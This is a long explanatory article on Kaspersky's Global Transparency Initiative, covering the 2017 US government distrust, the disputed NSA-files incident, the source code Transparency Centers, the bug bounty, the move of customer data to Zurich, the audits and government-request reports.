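# Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative and the move of customer data to Switzerland

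## Why Kaspersky was mistrusted in 2017, and what it promised

The Global Transparency Initiative (GTI) is a programme of code reviews, audits and bug bounties intended to let outsiders check the products and conduct of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based antivirus company. Kaspersky announced it on 23 October 2017, about six weeks after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software from their computers. The company later expanded the programme to include moving some customer data to Switzerland.

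Eugene Kaspersky, an engineer who had attended a KGB-sponsored school and worked for Russia's Ministry of Defence, founded the company in 1997. By 2017 it claimed 3,600 employees and 400 million users, according to the AFP report *US intel chiefs express doubts about Kaspersky security software* (2017). Its antivirus programs regularly ranked among the top five, and more than 85 percent of its revenue came from outside Russia.

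### What antivirus software can do on a computer

Malicious programs sometimes hide deep in the operating system, so antivirus products run with kernel-level access to find them. This access lets a product operate in the core of the operating system and reach everything on the device. Kaspersky Lab said in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* that its software, like its competitors', can see any file on the systems it protects.

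Much of an antivirus product's protection comes from a database of signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware, and from more general rules about how malware tends to behave. The program on the customer's computer compares files against these and blocks any that match. Because new malware appears all the time, the maker sends out frequent detection updates, which change what the program does without changing the program itself.

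Kaspersky's software also sends threat data and suspicious files from users' devices to the Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), the company's cloud system, which analyses them. If a customer has switched on KSN and automatic sample submission, the software can upload an unfamiliar file that looks malicious, and a Kaspersky analyst may open it. Analysts can also write a signature that requests a file from a user's computer. The company said that a separate group reviews each signature before release, and that outside researchers and competitors regularly take its signatures apart and would notice an improper one.

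Chris Wysopal, chief technology officer of the code-analysis firm Veracode, said in Dark Reading's *Kaspersky Lab Offers Up its Source Code for Inspection* (2017) that customers who install privileged software and accept live updates to it have "allowed an external party complete access" to their computers. That applies to any antivirus maker. Sean Kanuck, a former CIA officer, told AFP that talk of secret "back doors" in Kaspersky products was naive because many clients were paying the company to monitor everything on their networks.

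Customers receive finished files rather than source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. The company makes these files from the source code in a process called the software build, then signs them digitally. A review that finds nothing wrong in the source code therefore applies to the customer's copy only if the build used that same code and added nothing. The detection updates that arrive afterwards also need checking.

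### From the hearings to the September directive

American officials began publicly questioning Kaspersky around the start of 2017, amid wider alarm over Russian interference in the 2016 election. The company came up in at least five congressional committee hearings between March and July, according to *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court opinion in its later lawsuit. At the best known, on 11 May, Senator Marco Rubio asked six intelligence chiefs whether they would be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, all six said no, beginning with "a resounding no" from Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, but none specified a threat. The company replied that it had never helped any government with cyber espionage, and Eugene Kaspersky offered to testify.

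In late June FBI agents visited at least a dozen of the company's US employees at home. On 1 July, in an interview at the company's Moscow headquarters, Eugene Kaspersky offered to let the United States examine the source code and to move part of the company's research work there. Satter and Silchenko (2017), in *Russian anti-virus CEO offers up code for US govt scrutiny*, reported the offer for the Associated Press and added that nobody had produced firm evidence for the suspicions. They also noted that some sceptics worried less about the code than about the staff and the data they gathered. Eugene Kaspersky conceded that the company employed former Russian intelligence workers, "most probably" in sales to government customers, but said the internal network was too segregated for one rogue employee to abuse.

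An objection to the offer came almost at once. In *On the Inspection of Anti-Virus Source Code*, Lin (2017), a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, imagined that Russian intelligence had written a piece of malware and that Kaspersky's database held no signature for it. The omission might be innocent, because every such database is incomplete, or Russian intelligence might have asked for it. Reading the program would not show which, because the program only compares files with the signatures in the database. Reading the database would not help much either, since it lists what the product catches and not what it misses. Even if several rival products caught the malware, an inspector could conclude only that Kaspersky had left the signature out on purpose or was worse at its job. Lin stressed that the argument applied to any vendor and any government, so it showed a limit of code inspection and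 was not evidence against Kaspersky.

Despite the offer, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors on 11 July, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The electronics chain Best Buy also stopped selling the software.

On 13 September Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke signed Binding Operational Directive 17-01 (BOD 17-01), a compulsory order to civilian federal agencies. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01 and Establishment of Procedures* (2017), agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. At 90 days they were to begin removing them, unless the department told them otherwise in light of new information. The order did not cover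 national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, which fall outside the department's authority. It also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products or the company's threat intelligence and training services.

The department also invited Kaspersky to respond by 3 November with evidence or with proposals to reduce the risk. Duke finalized the directive in December, and Kaspersky went to court.

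Manfra (2017), in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 17-01*, testimony to a House subcommittee by the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, set out three concerns:

- certain Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence and other government agencies;
- Russian law allowed intelligence agencies to request or compel help from Kaspersky, and to intercept communications crossing Russian networks;
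- antivirus products have broad access to files and elevated privileges, which malicious actors could exploit.

In these points, the department was describing a position that someone could abuse, not accusing Kaspersky of wrongdoing. Manfra called the choice of an antivirus product a risk decision "ultimately based in trust." At an October hearing, Kanuck went further and testified that, because of Russian surveillance law, Kaspersky could give the Russian government access to federal computers passively, without willingly collaborating.

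Kaspersky disputed both the department's reading of Russian law and its evidence. In its reply to the directive, Kaspersky Lab (2017) argued that the Russian laws in question, including those governing the SORM surveillance system, applied to telecom companies and internet providers, and that it was neither. This answers only part of the department's second concern, because data sent to Moscow crosses the networks of providers that SORM does cover. Kaspersky's defence on that point was that it encrypted the traffic.

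Kaspersky objected in September that nobody had publicly presented credible evidence, and by November it was complaining of rumours and anonymous sources. Its objection, in effect, was that the case against it rested on news reports. That was partly fair as a criticism of Congress. Tatel quotes Rubio citing "open source reports" about Eugene Kaspersky's intelligence ties, and the Senate Armed Services Committee citing "reports" when it proposed a military ban in July. The objection is a weaker answer to the department, whose concerns about Russian law and the software's privileges did not depend on news reports. The public could not judge whether the government also held secret evidence. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who led the push for a government-wide ban, asked officials in October to declassify what they had.

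### The files from an NSA worker's computer

The most damaging stories appeared after the directive. On 5 October the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen National Security Agency (NSA) secrets in 2015 from the home computer of a contractor who used Kaspersky's antivirus. According to DW's summary of the report, *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017), the stolen material included details of how the agency penetrates foreign networks and the code it uses to do so.

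Five days later the New York Times described how the United States had reportedly found out. In its account, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the antivirus software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programs. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools* (2017).

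Kaspersky searched its logs and published a first account on 25 October and a longer one on 16 November. It had found one matching incident, which it dated to 2014. On 11 September of that year, a Kaspersky home product on a computer in the United States detected malware from the Equation Group. This was the company's name for a sophisticated spying operation that former NSA employees had told Reuters was an NSA project. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Preliminary results of the internal investigation* (2017), the user had KSN and automatic sample submission turned on. The software flagged a compressed archive as malicious and uploaded it. An analyst opened it and found malware, source code for more malware, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted.

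The company said it carried out that order within days, kept only the malware files, and shared the archive with nobody. It also said the secrets might have escaped another way. The user had apparently switched off the antivirus to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which contained a backdoor that could have let strangers into the machine. Kaspersky Lab (2017) reported in its November summary that its product detected 121 other items of malware there over two months.

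Some of this is common ground. Kaspersky's software was on the computer, it recognised secret American hacking tools as malware, and it copied them to the company along with classified documents. The press reports and the company differ on nearly everything after that:

| | Press reports, October 2017 | Kaspersky's account |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2015 | September to November 2014 |
| What the software looked for | Classified files and code names of US programs | Malware signatures only |
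| Where the files went | To the Russian government | To Kaspersky, which deleted the archive |
| Intruders in Kaspersky's network | Israeli intelligence, watching Russian hackers exploit Kaspersky's access | One intrusion, known as Duqu 2.0, and no sign of Russian spies |

Kaspersky denied ever writing signatures that searched for classification markings, but it had found one from 2015 that looked for strings such as "secret" and "pass". An analyst had written it to catch a known piece of spyware that searched for files with such names. The company suggested that a spy watching the analyst's screen could have misread the work. That is possible, but it does not explain why the Times described searches for the code names of particular programs rather than generic words.

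Outsiders also could not check the deletion. The company planned to give the full technical details to a trusted third party under the GTI, but in the autumn of 2017 outsiders had only its word. Reuters noted in Fortune's *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017) that Kaspersky had not said how often it took harmless, non-executable files from customers' machines. Former employees had told Reuters in July that the company did so to help identify suspected hackers.

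The computer's owner was probably Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer employed by the NSA rather than a contractor. He pleaded guilty on 1 December 2017 to keeping classified material at home in Maryland between 2010 and March 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention of Classified National Defense Information* gives his sentence as 66 months and mentions neither Kaspersky nor Russia. Krebs on Security (2017) pointed out that the link between Pho and the Kaspersky incident comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the Times. Pho's Maryland home is consistent with Kaspersky's finding that the user's internet address belonged to the Baltimore area.

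The agreed facts may matter more to the argument about trust than the disputed ones. By Kaspersky's own account, the software worked as designed and the user had consented to the uploads, but American secrets still ended up with a company headquartered in Moscow.

### The five pledges and the questions behind them

Kaspersky announced the GTI on 23 October, two days before it published its first account of the incident. Kaspersky Lab's *Trust first* (2017) lists five measures for the initial phase:

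1. An independent review of the source code, to begin by the first quarter of 2018. Similar reviews of software updates and detection rules would follow, with no date given.
2. An independent assessment of how the company develops its software and manages risks in its supply chain, also to begin by the first quarter of 2018.
3. New controls on how the company processes data, developed with an independent party able to attest that the company complied with them, by the first quarter of 2018.
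4. Three Transparency Centers, where trusted partners could examine reviews of the code, updates and detection rules. The first would open in 2018, and all three, in Asia, Europe and the United States, by 2020.
5. Bug bounties, the rewards paid to outside researchers who report security flaws, of up to $100,000 for the most severe ones, by the end of 2017.

Eugene Kaspersky said in the announcement, "We've nothing to hide." The company had not yet named any reviewer. Meyer (2017) observed in *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again* that letting governments inspect code was not new, since Microsoft already did so to reassure agencies that Windows had no back doors. Opening the detection rules and updates as well partly met Lin's objection, although an inspector still could not tell why a rule was missing.

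The dispute had by then run together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Most of the pledges addressed whether the code was free of back doors and flaws. Reviewers can look for back doors and bug bounty hunters for flaws, but this only helps if the code they examine matches what customers run. Wysopal welcomed the plan and thought all security vendors should do the same, but he doubted that transparency could entirely remove the risk when the adversary was a state.

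The 2014 incident depended on which files left the customer's computer, who could open them, and whether anyone else was watching. It required no flaw in the code. Only the third pledge dealt with this directly. In it, Kaspersky promised controls on how data was handled but did not say that the data would leave Russia. The plan to move some of it to Zurich came in 2018.

Whether Moscow can compel the company depends on Russian law and on how much pressure the Russian state could put on the company's owners and staff. A code review cannot settle this, because a company with a clean product can still receive an order later. None of the five pledges dealt with the problem. The October list did not include Eugene Kaspersky's July offer to move part of the research work to the United States, which might have put some of that work out of Moscow's reach.

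## Source code review, Transparency Centers and the bug bounty

In October 2017, Kaspersky planned to show its source code only to regulators and authorised law enforcement agencies, according to *Astrologers proclaim 2018 the year of transparency. Our bug bounty just increased* (Kaspersky, 2017). Reviewers would read the code under close supervision in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a secured room of the kind governments use for classified material, and would not take away a copy.

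Kaspersky has widened access to include business customers and partners from any country, alongside government agencies responsible for cybersecurity. But it now refuses any intelligence or law enforcement agency with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations, which would presumably exclude the NSA. This protects customers, because an agency that writes malware could study the code to learn how to evade the antivirus, but it also excludes some of a government's most capable inspectors.

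Kaspersky describes academics, journalists and independent security experts, who are the most likely to publish what they find, as potential visitors "in the future".

### What happens on a visit

1. The visitor applies by email. Kaspersky can turn down a request that it thinks could cause a security breach.
2. The visitor chooses one of three levels of review. In the lightest, the "blue piste", Kaspersky's staff explain how the company develops software and handles data, and they can demonstrate a code review. The deepest covers the critical parts of the source code.
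3. On arrival the visitor shows identification and goes through a security check, as Techzine described after a press tour of the Zurich center.
4. The visitor reads the material with Kaspersky's experts on hand to explain it. Access is read-only, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*, and Kaspersky warns that it will report any abuse to the police.
5. The visitor can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the version that Kaspersky distributes.

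Until July 2023, visitors could see the source code of only Kaspersky's flagship consumer and business products. They can now see the code of every product that runs on the customer's own machines. They can also examine all versions of the software and its detection updates, documents on secure development and testing, and a list of the products' components. Kaspersky also offers the scripts that build the software and the source code of the cloud services that receive and store customers' data.

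Kaspersky's published access rules set no minimum or maximum length for a visit. They would allow a reviewer to spend either an afternoon or three weeks on an unfamiliar program, which would make for very different reviews. Kaspersky provides the material "for consultation purposes only" and does not state whether visitors may run their own analysis tools or publish their findings.

### Thirteen centers and 67 visits

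Kaspersky opened its first center in Zurich on 13 November 2018. The network then grew as follows:

| Period | Opened | Closed or moved | Total at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zurich | | 1 |
| 2019 | Madrid | | 2 |
| 2020 | São Paulo, Kuala Lumpur | Zurich center moved into a data center | 4 |
| 2021 | New Brunswick, Canada | | 5 |
| First half of 2022 | Tokyo, Singapore, Woburn (United States) | New Brunswick closed, replaced by Woburn | 7 |
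| July 2022 to end of 2023 | Rome, Utrecht, Riyadh, Kigali | | 11 |
| 2024–2025 | Istanbul, Seoul, Bogotá | Woburn closed | 13 |

Kaspersky had promised three Transparency Centers by 2020, in Asia, Europe and the United States. It had four by then, but it did not open one in the United States until 2022, and it closed that center in 2024. That year the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, barred the company from updating its antivirus software on American computers after 29 September.

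All thirteen remaining centers were still open in late 2026, though they do not all offer the same service. Kaspersky opened Rome and Utrecht for the blue piste only, which is a briefing rather than a code review. It said visitors had requested this option most since 2018.

The Transparency Centers have had few visitors. Kaspersky's *Scaling Security*, its sustainability report for 2024 and 2025, counts 67 visits since the programme began, or fewer than ten a year across the network. Techzine reported a figure of 57 companies and government employees and described the interest as minor. Its reporter had toured the Zurich center when there were nine centers in all.

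The company's figures also suggest that visits fell steeply. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative*, which covers 2022 and 2023, gives 34 visits for those two years and 60 "reviews" of products since the start. The later report adds seven product reviews for 2024 and 2025. Since 60 and 7 make 67, the company seems to have counted visits and reviews as the same thing. If so, visits fell from 34 in 2022 and 2023 to seven in 2024 and 2025, while the network grew from 11 centers to 13.

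It is therefore hard to know how often anyone has read the code, because a "review" in these totals might be a blue-piste briefing. A press release from Kaspersky (2026) adds to the confusion by giving 67 visits and seven product reviews as totals since the launch, which would mean that only about one visit in ten involved a product review.

No visitor appears to have published findings from a code review, favourable or unfavourable. Kaspersky publishes the number of visits but no results.

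The independent review that Kaspersky promised to begin by early 2018 has produced no public results either. In October 2017 Meyer reported that "an internationally recognized authority" would conduct it. According to Dark Reading, the plan covered technical audits, a search for vulnerabilities and an analysis of risks in the software's design.

By May 2018 Kaspersky was proposing to give the work to a non-profit organisation that had yet to be created and that other companies could join (Fortune, 2018). In its answers to customers' questions, Kaspersky said the outside organisation would review the code and log Kaspersky employees' access to customer data held in Switzerland. Later that year it postponed appointing the organisation to a second phase of the programme. Its list of milestones, which runs to 2026, does not include such an appointment.

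### Matching the code to the customer's copy

The rebuilding step is meant to show that the code a visitor reads is the code that customers run.

Suppose a bank sends an engineer to a Transparency Center with a program file copied from one of the bank's computers. She calculates the file's hash, a short string derived from its contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. She then rebuilds the same version of the program from the source code and calculates the hash of the result.

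Some harmless differences can stop the fingerprints from matching. The bank's copy carries Kaspersky's digital signature, which only Kaspersky can produce, so she has to leave the signature out of the comparison. Build tools may also insert the date and time. Once she has accounted for these differences, matching fingerprints are strong evidence that the bank's program was built from the source code she reviewed.

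The result depends on where her copy came from. Kaspersky describes the check as a comparison with "publicly available" files. If she had used the public download instead of the bank's own file, she would have missed any special version sent only to the bank. She also has to trust the build tools. A compromised tool could add the same hidden function to both copies, and the fingerprints would still match.

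On Tuesday a new detection update arrives. The program file has not changed, so Monday's match still holds. But the antivirus may now flag a document it ignored on Monday and, if the bank has switched on KSN and automatic sample submission, send a copy to Kaspersky. The engineer cannot tell from Monday's work whether the new rule is legitimate. She could return to inspect it, because the centers hold all versions of the updates, but the rule would already be running on the bank's computers.

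In response to a New York Times article of 1 January 2018, Kaspersky argued that it could not secretly send a malicious update to a single user, because all its signatures are visible to users and it digitally signs its updates. Signing stops an outsider from forging an update, but it does not prevent Kaspersky itself from sending a malicious one, willingly or under orders. Visibility is the better argument, but a rule sent to everyone can still search for a file that only a few people have, which is roughly what the press reports of October 2017 alleged.

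Cloud services are harder to verify. Visitors can read the code that receives and stores customers' files, but that code runs on Kaspersky's servers, so a customer such as a bank has no copy of its own to compare with the code it reviewed.

In May 2018 Kaspersky (2018) announced a plan that would have gone much further than occasional visits to review source code. The company would move its software build to Zurich and, by the end of that year, start assembling and signing its products and detection databases there before sending them to customers worldwide. An independent organisation would be able to verify that what customers received matched the source code provided for audit.

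Under this plan, an independent reviewer could have checked updates as well as the original program. The plan did not cover the people who wrote the code and the detection rules. Assembling the software in Switzerland could have shown that customers received what Kaspersky's programmers had written, but a reviewer would still have had to judge whether it was harmless.

Kaspersky deferred the plan within six months. When the Zurich center opened in November, the company described software assembly as part of "phase two", according to Israel Defense's *Kaspersky Lab Starts Data Processing for European Users*. The only date Kaspersky gave for this phase was "after 2018".

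There is no sign that Kaspersky ever moved its software assembly to Switzerland. The company's account of what it has relocated there covers data storage and processing, and its plans for 2026 and 2027 do not mention assembly. This is probably Kaspersky's most important unfulfilled promise on code review, because it was the only one that would have tied every release to inspected code. Kaspersky did commission audits of how it develops and releases detection updates, but auditing that process does not check each update against its source code.

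### The bug bounty

Kaspersky raised the top reward in its bug bounty programme to $100,000 on 6 March 2018, about two months after the deadline it had set itself. The programme began in 2016 and had until then paid between $300 and $5,000, according to Kaspersky's *Bugs beware!*, so the new maximum was 20 times the old one. Researchers took part through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws.

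For the top reward, Kaspersky (2018) required researchers to find a way to run malicious code on a customer's computer through the channel that delivers database updates. The code had to run without the user noticing, have the antivirus program's high privileges, and survive a restart. Other flaws that let an attacker run code remotely would earn $5,000 to $20,000. At first the new rewards covered test versions of two Windows products. Kaspersky later added its password manager, its Linux product for businesses and its VPN.

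The company had chosen a relevant target, since someone who took over the update channel could do much of what American officials feared. But the bounty pays people who find ways for an outsider to break into the channel. The officials were also worried that Kaspersky might use the channel itself at Moscow's request, which would not require a bug.

From March 2018 to the end of 2025, Kaspersky paid $97,770 for 77 reports, an average of about $1,270 each. The total is smaller than a single top reward, so nobody has collected one. The largest payment Kaspersky has announced was $23,000 in 2019, to a group called the Imaginary team, for finding a flaw that could have let an outsider run any code on a user's PC with system privileges. Kaspersky fixed the flaw. Its sustainability reports describe all the bug reports it received as concerning "minor vulnerabilities", which hardly fits this flaw.

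Low payments might mean that the products have few serious flaws or that few skilled people looked for them. The published totals don't show which, because Kaspersky does not say how many researchers took part or how long they spent.

On 25 March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, HackerOne disabled Kaspersky's bug bounty programme, blocked the company's access and froze funds meant for researchers who had already reported flaws, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne kicks Kaspersky’s bug bounty program off its platform* (2022). Vumetric linked the decision to the sanctions on Russia and Belarus. Kaspersky called it "unilateral action". Computable reported that HackerOne also stopped working with other Russian security companies.

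Kaspersky moved the public programme to another platform, Yogosha, the same year. Rewarded reports have become rarer since the early years, though not necessarily because of the switch. According to its status updates, Kaspersky rewarded 37 reports between March 2018 and late 2020, or about 14 a year. It rewarded another 22 by the end of 2023 and 18 over the next two years, or seven to nine a year.

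### Objections from outside experts

Kaspersky offers more access than most competitors. In a 2025 comparison that Kaspersky cites, only three of 14 leading security vendors had centers for source code review. The objections below would apply to all three.

A security product contains far more code than a visitor can read line by line, so reviewers have to choose where to look. Kaspersky focuses the deepest review on critical parts of the code and provides its own experts as guides. This saves time, but it also gives people with a stake in the result some influence over what the reviewer sees.

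Even full access to source code may help reviewers less than it seems to. When Russia demanded to inspect American companies' software in 2017, experts quoted in Computerworld's *Is source code inspection a security risk?* played down the danger, saying that source code makes flaws easier to find but is far from the "keys to the kingdom". If they are right that it gives only limited help to a hostile government looking for weaknesses, customers should also expect less from a friendly reviewer.

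A reviewer who finds a flaw may be unable to tell whether someone planted it, and the company can fix it and thank the finder either way. The flaw the Imaginary team discovered lets outsiders run any code on a PC, which gives them much the same power as a back door. Nothing suggests that anyone created this one deliberately. But a programmer who wanted to hide a back door would have good reason to make it look like a mistake, and the code alone would seldom reveal the intention.

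Wysopal, the Veracode executive who had welcomed the initiative, told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that a review gives only a snapshot of the software. In his view, someone outside the company should review each update. In its response to the New York Times article, Kaspersky promised that experts would be able to review all later code updates, and the centers do make these available. But with seven product reviews in two years, visitors cannot have examined more than a small fraction of what the company released.

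Others thought code review missed the point. Blake Darche, chief security officer of the firm Area 1 and a former NSA worker, told the Los Angeles Times that he did not see how it addressed the allegations "in any meaningful way". Senator Shaheen called the review "a red herring", because Russian law would still let the Kremlin monitor Kaspersky's data transmissions.

Dark Reading asked Kaspersky how the programme addressed the company's alleged relationship with the Russian government. Kaspersky's statement began "Recent allegations aside" and argued that all security vendors should have their products independently checked. John Bambenek of Fidelis Cybersecurity was more hopeful than Darche or Shaheen. He considered the reports of hackers searching Kaspersky's data for American secrets especially damaging, and thought the promised controls on data processing "might" address them.

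## Moving data to Zurich and auditing the company

On 15 May 2018 Kaspersky promised for the first time to move customer data out of Russia. It said that by the end of 2019 a data center in Zurich would store and process all the information that users in Europe, North America, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia shared with KSN, and that more countries would follow.

Meyer (2018), in *From Moscow to Zurich*, quoted the company as saying it chose Zurich because Switzerland had been neutral for two centuries and had strong data protection laws. A spokesman, Stefan Rojacher, described the plan more modestly to DW, as moving "some of our data storage and processing to a neutral region". His description proved more accurate, as the company did not move all of its data storage and processing.

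### Delivery against the timetable

Kaspersky signed contracts with two data center companies in Zurich, Interxion and NTS, and began processing European users' files there on 13 November 2018. Exactly a year later, Kaspersky (2019) announced that it was moving the data of American and Canadian customers. It now expected to finish by the end of 2020, and Kaspersky (2020) declared the relocation complete on 18 November that year.

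| Users in | Promised for | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | End of 2019 | Apparently by November 2019 |
| United States and Canada | End of 2019 | By November 2020 |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia | End of 2019 | By November 2020 |
| 14 other Asia-Pacific countries | No date | By November 2020 |
| Rest of North America | End of 2019 | 2022 |
| Latin America and the Middle East | No date | March 2022 |

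Kaspersky declared the move complete almost eleven months late, but it had moved data from 18 Asia-Pacific countries instead of the four it first named. Africa and China are still not on its list.

### One suspicious file from Germany

Suppose a bookkeeper in Hamburg saves an email attachment that her Kaspersky antivirus does not recognise. She has switched on KSN and automatic sample submission.

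1. The antivirus asks KSN's servers what they know about the file. Eugene Kaspersky (2022), in *Kaspersky’s operations amid the current geopolitical situation*, told customers that these servers stood in different countries around the world, so her query does not necessarily go to Zurich.
2. KSN does not know the file, and it looks malicious. The antivirus uploads a copy, along with metadata describing it. Before the move the copy went to Russia, and now it goes to Zurich.
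3. Kaspersky's automated systems analyse the copy. They used to do this in Russia and now do it in Zurich.
4. If the file needs a closer look, a human analyst may open it. Kaspersky has not announced that it moved any analysts to Switzerland, and one who works elsewhere would have to reach the file over a network.
5. Kaspersky turns the result into a detection rule, adds it to the antivirus database, signs the database and sends it to customers, including the bookkeeper. The assembly and signing apparently never moved to Zurich.

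If the antivirus had uploaded the 2014 archive of NSA files in 2021, the archive would have gone to Switzerland. An analyst could still have opened it, found the classification markings and told Eugene Kaspersky.

### What stayed outside Switzerland

The move covered fewer kinds of data than Kaspersky had promised. When the first European files moved in November 2018, the company postponed moving "several kinds of anonymized threat and usage statistics" until later phases, according to Israel Defense. Kaspersky's list of milestones includes no later move of those statistics. Its 2020 and 2022 announcements describe the data in Zurich as malicious and suspicious files.

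Kaspersky also kept data centers in Russia. Computer Weekly's headline, *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia*, went further than the company's own announcement, which concerned customers in particular countries. TÜV Austria's *Certificate* (2022), a security certification of the KSN systems that deliver and store files, covers nine data centers: four in Moscow, two in the Zurich area, and one each in Frankfurt, Toronto and Beijing. The certificate does not show whose data is where, so the Moscow sites may hold only Russian customers' files. But TÜV Austria issued the certificate to Kaspersky Lab JSC in Moscow, so the Russian company was also responsible for managing the security of the Swiss storage.

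The relocation plan also did not include research staff or programmers. This matters because moving a server changes who can seize it, but does not by itself change who can reach its data over a network.

In 2018, Kaspersky told customers that "any access to this data is meticulously logged", as Meyer reported. In 2021 it added that "no third party can directly or indirectly access our infrastructure or data", in a statement that DataBreaches.net reproduced in *Kaspersky releases its first transparency report* (2021). Neither assurance rules out access by Kaspersky's own employees in Russia, and the US Commerce Department reached its own conclusion about such access in 2024.

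Swiss law helps most against physical seizure, because Russian police cannot search a building in Zurich without Swiss cooperation. Storing data there offers much less protection if an employee in Moscow can open it remotely. Swiss law might forbid the company to hand over what the employee found, but the Swiss authorities could enforce that only if they learned of the handover.

### The supervisor who was never appointed

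Access logs reassure outsiders only if someone independent reads them. The non-profit organisation that Kaspersky had proposed as its code reviewer was also meant to supervise data storage and processing from Switzerland.

Kaspersky never announced a supervisor, and there is no sign that anyone founded the non-profit.

The Hamburg example leaves open who opened the bookkeeper's file and from which country. A supervisor with the logs could have answered this. Kaspersky has published no figures on such access. It has instead offered periodic audits by accountants and certifiers, which test something other than who opens files and from where.

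### The audits

Kaspersky has used two kinds of audit, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, which are the rules and technical barriers meant to prevent errors and abuse. A Type 1 audit covers the design of these controls at one date, and a Type 2 audit also covers how they worked over a period. For ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certifier checks whether the company identifies its risks and acts on them.

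| Announced or issued | Audit | Auditor | Date or period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | SOC 2 Type 1 | Unnamed Big Four firm | A single date | Detection updates for Windows and Unix servers |
| February 2020 | ISO/IEC 27001:2013 | TÜV Austria | Certified from 13 December 2019 | Delivery and storage of KSN files |
| February 2022 | ISO/IEC 27001:2013 | TÜV Austria | Valid to 12 December 2022 | KSN files and statistics |
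| 2022 | SOC 2 Type 1 | Unnamed Big Four firm | Audit work from January to April 2022 | Development and release of detection updates |
| June 2023 | SOC 2 Type 2 | Unnamed | December 2022 to May 2023 | Detection updates for Windows and Unix |
| November 2024 | SOC 2 Type 2 | Unnamed | August 2023 to July 2024 | Detection updates for Windows and Unix |
| October 2025 | SOC 2 Type 2 | Unnamed | August 2024 to July 2025 | Detection updates for Windows and Unix |
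| November 2025 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Unnamed | Recertification | KSN files and statistics |
| September 2026 | SOC 2 Type 2 | Unnamed | August 2025 to July 2026 | Detection updates for Windows and Unix |

All the SOC 2 audits concern detection updates and don't examine where the bookkeeper's file goes or who can read it. Only the ISO certifications deal with the stored files.

Kaspersky has never publicly named its SOC 2 auditor. In 2019 it was one of the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms, but the contract barred the company from naming it, according to Kaspersky's *Global, Transparent, Trusted* (2019). A Big Four firm also did the 2022 audit, which covered the company's policies and the network and physical security of the systems behind the updates, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky successfully receives SOC 2 certification again*. Since announcing its first Type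 2 audit (Kaspersky, 2023), the company has described the auditor only as "independent". Customers can request the full reports, but the public cannot judge the auditor's reputation.

The audits have become more thorough in other ways. Kaspersky (2024) reported the first audit to cover a full year. That audit and the next two, reported in *Verifying trust* (Kaspersky, 2025) and Kaspersky (2026), cover August 2023 to July 2026 without a gap. The 2024 audit covered the systems where Kaspersky writes, stores, reviews, compiles, tests and releases its detection databases. The auditors interviewed staff, watched them work and inspected documents. In 2025 and 2026 they also repeated some manual checks themselves.

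The 2024 audit applied only two of the five SOC 2 criteria, security and availability. It left out confidentiality and privacy, which relate more closely to customers' fears.

Suppose, for example, that a second employee must approve every new detection rule. An auditor might pick 40 rules from the past year and check that each was approved. If one employee had been adding rules without approval, the auditor would have a fair chance of noticing. Such an audit is therefore useful evidence for Eugene Kaspersky's 2017 claim that one rogue employee could not abuse the company's systems, at least where updates are concerned.

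If Russian intelligence wanted a rule that searches for certain documents, and managers ordered both employees to approve it, the change would be authorized. Kaspersky's auditors concluded that its databases were protected against unauthorized changes, but an auditor who checks approvals does not ask why a manager wanted the rule.

The audits could also miss a hidden function in the antivirus program, because they cover the databases rather than the program. Finding one would require a code review, such as those the Transparency Centers offer.

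The ISO certifications have a similar limit. A certifier checks that Kaspersky manages access according to its own security rules, and those rules could allow staff in Moscow to open files in Zurich. Kaspersky (2020) announced the first certification, which covered data centers in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow, and Kaspersky (2025) gave the same four cities for the latest. Elsewhere, the company's website gives a different list of locations in the certified network (Germany, Singapore, China, Brazil and Russia), but both lists include Russia.

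### Requests from governments

Since 2021 Kaspersky has also published how many requests it receives from governments and police forces. It divides them into requests for user data and requests for technical help, such as malware analysis. Its stated policy is never to give governments access to user data or its infrastructure, hand over encryption keys, or add undeclared functions to its products.

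The early figures show that Russian authorities did ask for user data. Kaspersky's *Law Enforcement and Government Requests Report*, which covers 2020 and the first half of 2021, and Kaspersky's *Law Enforcement and Government Requests Report* (2022), which covers the rest of 2021, give the following totals for the two years:

| | All countries | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 366 | 220 |
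| Requests for user data | 61 | 58 |
| Requests for user data that Kaspersky approved | 0 | 0 |

Kaspersky was also stricter with Russia over requests for technical help. In 2020 it rejected 31 of Russia's 66 requests and none of the 66 from other countries.

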